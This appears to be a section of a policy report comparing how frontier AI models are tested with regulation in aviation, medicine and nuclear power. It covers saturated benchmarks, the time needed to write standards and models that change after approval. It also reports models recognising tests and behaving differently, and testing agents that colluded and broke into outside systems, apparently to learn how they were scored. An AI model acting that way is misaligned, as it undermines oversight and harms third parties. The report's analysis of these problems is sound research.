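Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, it warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so few tasks can show the limits of a strong model's ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR's range for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a standard had required extra safeguards above a horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have determined from that range whether the model needed them.

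Another suite, Think Fast, tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its developers used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and reports that it came close to "saturating" the suite, or scoring too high for the test to measure it well.

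Testers can write harder tasks, and METR did so in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to grade them, which brings back the disagreements between graders that the Network found. The title of METR's account of its November results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes research-related abilities as "getting harder to measure".

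Medicines regulators use doubtful proxies too, as the dispute over amyloid in Alzheimer's drug trials showed, but they can follow patients for years to check whether a proxy predicted their health. Reports of fraud and hacking by AI agents could eventually provide similar evidence about those harms, but not about a catastrophe that has never happened. Meltdowns are also too rare for nuclear engineers to rely on past cases, so they calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has a comparable list of components and failure rates for a frontier model. The case for a common pass mark is therefore much weaker in AI than in the other sectors, although a common way of reporting uncertainty would be useful right away.

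### The time it takes to write a standard

An older ISO project planner allows three years for an international standard by default and two on an accelerated schedule, which committees don't always keep to. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) extended the revision of a directory of trade terms from 24 months to 36 because the project leader thought two years was too short.

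In METR's original chart, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, it would double nine times in 36 months, a 512-fold increase. If a model had a 12-hour horizon when the committee first met, its successor would have a horizon of 6,144 hours, or about three years of full-time work, when the standard came out. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table shows. The seven-month doubling time is the average that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for 2019 to early 2025.

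| Time to write the standard | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | About 5 times | About 2.4 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | About 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | About 35 times |

There are good reasons to doubt the largest figure. Some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that models went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) also estimates that the leading models' horizons may need to be cut by about 30% to correct for errors in the human completion times, though the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Naam adds that horizons on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend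 implies.

Agents have still improved quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A committee that started in March to decide which research tasks agents could be trusted with would have had to revise its answer before finishing its first draft.

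Even documents much quicker to write than ISO standards have fallen behind AI progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the international report on AI safety needed an update before its next edition. Outside testing also lags. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a full evaluation, and in early September 2026 its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

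One argument that the problem is only one of degree is that standards bodies could use faster procedures. According to training material from Standards Norway, an ISO standard can take as little as nine months if the committee skips the optional stages. If horizons double every four months, they would still grow about fivefold in that time, but that is much easier to plan for than 512-fold growth.

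How long a testing standard stays useful depends on what it specifies. A rule that testers must record the number of attempts would make as much sense in 2029 as it does now, but a list of 100 hacking puzzles might be useless within a year. A standard could include the recording rule and give a small group authority to replace the puzzles every few months. Governments would then need to trust that group, because its choice of puzzles would largely determine which models look dangerous.

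### Products that change after the test

A medicine's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but frontier developers keep changing their models, the tools attached to them and the safeguards around them. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had released a further version, Astra 6.2, by late November, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. A developer may also give an unchanged model a web browser, or loosen a filter after biologists complain that it blocks ordinary questions. Either change could make an earlier test result misleading.

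Medical software raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, explain that the FDA designed its approval process for physical devices such as pacemakers. The company produces identical copies of an approved design and needs another review for any significant change. Under this process, software that learns from new scans would need repeated reviews, or would have to stay only as accurate as it was when first approved.

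The FDA can approve changes to a medical device's software in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", for which it completed guidance in December 2024. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will check each one and how it will monitor the results. A company whose software finds lung tumours might plan to retrain it twice a year, and to release an update only if the software still found 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of images. Once the FDA had approved the plan, the company could release these updates without applying each time. Extending the software to liver tumours would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

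Fruits and colleagues would go further and have the FDA approve the manufacturer's system for testing and monitoring its software, instead of one fixed version of the software. Their organisation receives money from companies and generally favours lighter regulation, but the idea is reasonable for a product with a narrow purpose.

A change plan, which sets out in advance how a product may be updated and tested, is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to medical software. Software that detects tumours has one job, so the company and the FDA know what to measure after an update. A frontier developer that retrains a model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into networks. The plan would have to cover every dangerous ability that could improve by accident, and testers don't have a complete list.

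Aircraft change too, so the FAA and EASA sort changes by how novel they are and examine only some of them closely. Regulators sometimes miss a change, as Boeing's late extension of MCAS showed. AI institutes could sort changes in a similar way. A common standard might limit each result to a named version with named tools and safeguards, and require a new test after certain events, such as a large rise in a model's score on a short set of hacking puzzles or its first access to the internet. The institutes would also need prompt notice of changes, which most of them have no power to demand.

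### Models that recognise a test

A frontier AI model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test, whereas an aircraft flies the same way with an inspector on board. In 2025, researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, showed leading models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. The best models distinguished them far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included a suspicion of being tested in more than a tenth of the conversations in one audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model linked to this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often. These models are now more than a year old, and the rates depend heavily on how realistic the test is.

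Such counts miss any suspicion that the model keeps out of its written reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. However, a model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. Recognition most affects tests of whether a model chooses to do harm, because good conduct under observation is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is less informative because the model might have held back.

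An AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. By contrast, the cheating that American regulators revealed at Volkswagen in 2015 was deliberate. Engineers had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Investigators could look for those instructions in the software and hold the company responsible, and the EU later added tests on the road.

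Under a common standard, institutes can compare results most easily if they all use the same published test, but a published test is also the easiest for a model to recognise, particularly if its text ends up in the training data. The institutes could publish the method and keep the scenarios secret, or compare behaviour in the test with records of ordinary use. For the second option, they would need records that only developers hold, and would have to protect the users whose conversations are in them.

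### Harm before anything goes on sale

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 came from AI agents that customers could not yet use. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, links to OpenAI's account of another breach, of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, during hacking tests on 19 July. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

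A rule that applied only when a company put a model on the market would have prevented none of this. It would also miss the period when developers use a new model themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Employees using the strongest one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People tend to judge their own productivity poorly, so that figure deserves little weight, but it does show that the company was relying on the models before outsiders could.

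Other sectors also run dangerous tests. New medicines sometimes injure volunteers in early trials, and test pilots have died in prototypes. But those sectors have an earlier checkpoint than frontier AI does. A company normally needs permission from the FDA before it gives a new drug to people in the United States, and from an aviation authority before it flies an experimental aircraft. A nuclear operator needs a licence long before it sells electricity. The difference is largely legal, because governments could introduce a similar checkpoint for training or testing powerful agents.

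Testing accidents are somewhat more worrying in AI than in aviation because they can spread farther. A crashing prototype aircraft endangers its crew and the people beneath it, whereas an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a hospital in Nairobi within seconds. The first common rules could therefore cover how to isolate a test, who monitors it and when to stop it. Institutes would have to follow these rules too, because they often test models with weakened safeguards. A developer could reasonably refuse to give a model to an institute that could not contain it, and checks by foreign partners might reassure both the developer and the institute.

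### Secret findings and a handful of developers

Unlike a description of a drug's side effects, findings about a frontier model can help someone make a weapon. They can also reveal how to build stronger models faster, which is both a commercial secret and a safety concern.

METR ran into this problem when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on hidden evidence, and it included a table of the subjects it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the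 evidence supports the conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of successful methods would help its rivals. Naam nevertheless calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published much more about its own agents. A company could use the same explanation to hide something embarrassing. An institute could reduce that risk by letting a second institute read the full evidence under the same duty of confidentiality.

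Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR's position with that of bank examiners, who work under much stricter standards of independence. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but METR's access still depends on company policy. Most national institutes are in the same position, and the small number of developers makes each refusal a bigger loss. If one of five companies refuses to cooperate, an institute can't learn about that company's models by testing the others'.

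Mutual trust is possible even when a few companies dominate an industry. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, yet dozens of countries that build none run competent aviation authorities. Those countries receive the aircraft itself, with its manuals and maintenance records, and can refuse to register it. A country that uses a closed AI model receives only answers sent from a company's servers. Common standards could make this dependence less damaging if they required the few institutes with access to share their logs, version details and known gaps with partners.

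### The sectors compared

The entries describe the usual position in each sector, and individual countries differ.

| Feature | Aviation | Medicines | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence linking tests to harm | Target failure rates and long accident records | Clinical trials and follow-up of patients, with some doubtful proxies | Known failure rates of parts, but few serious accidents | No settled link, and models outgrow the tests |
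| Time between new products | Years | Years | Often decades | Months |
| Changes after approval | Authorities review the significant ones | Active ingredient stays fixed; regulators review important changes in production | Regulators review the significant ones | Developers can change the model, tools and safeguards, usually without outside approval |
| Response to being tested | Aircraft don't normally recognise a test, though staff do | Medicines can't, though patients and factory staff can | Reactors don't, though operators know when inspectors visit | Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently |
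| Control before market entry | Permission for experimental flights | Permission for human trials | Licences for construction and operation | Mostly voluntary, despite incidents during testing |
| Secrecy | Mainly commercial | Mainly commercial and patient data | Security details and private peer reviews | Commercial secrets and findings that could help attackers or rival developers |
| Producers and access | Few makers of large airliners, but importers can demand evidence | Many makers, and regulators can inspect or refuse | Few reactor builders, but national regulators can enter plants | Few developers, mostly American or Chinese, on whom most institutes depend for access |
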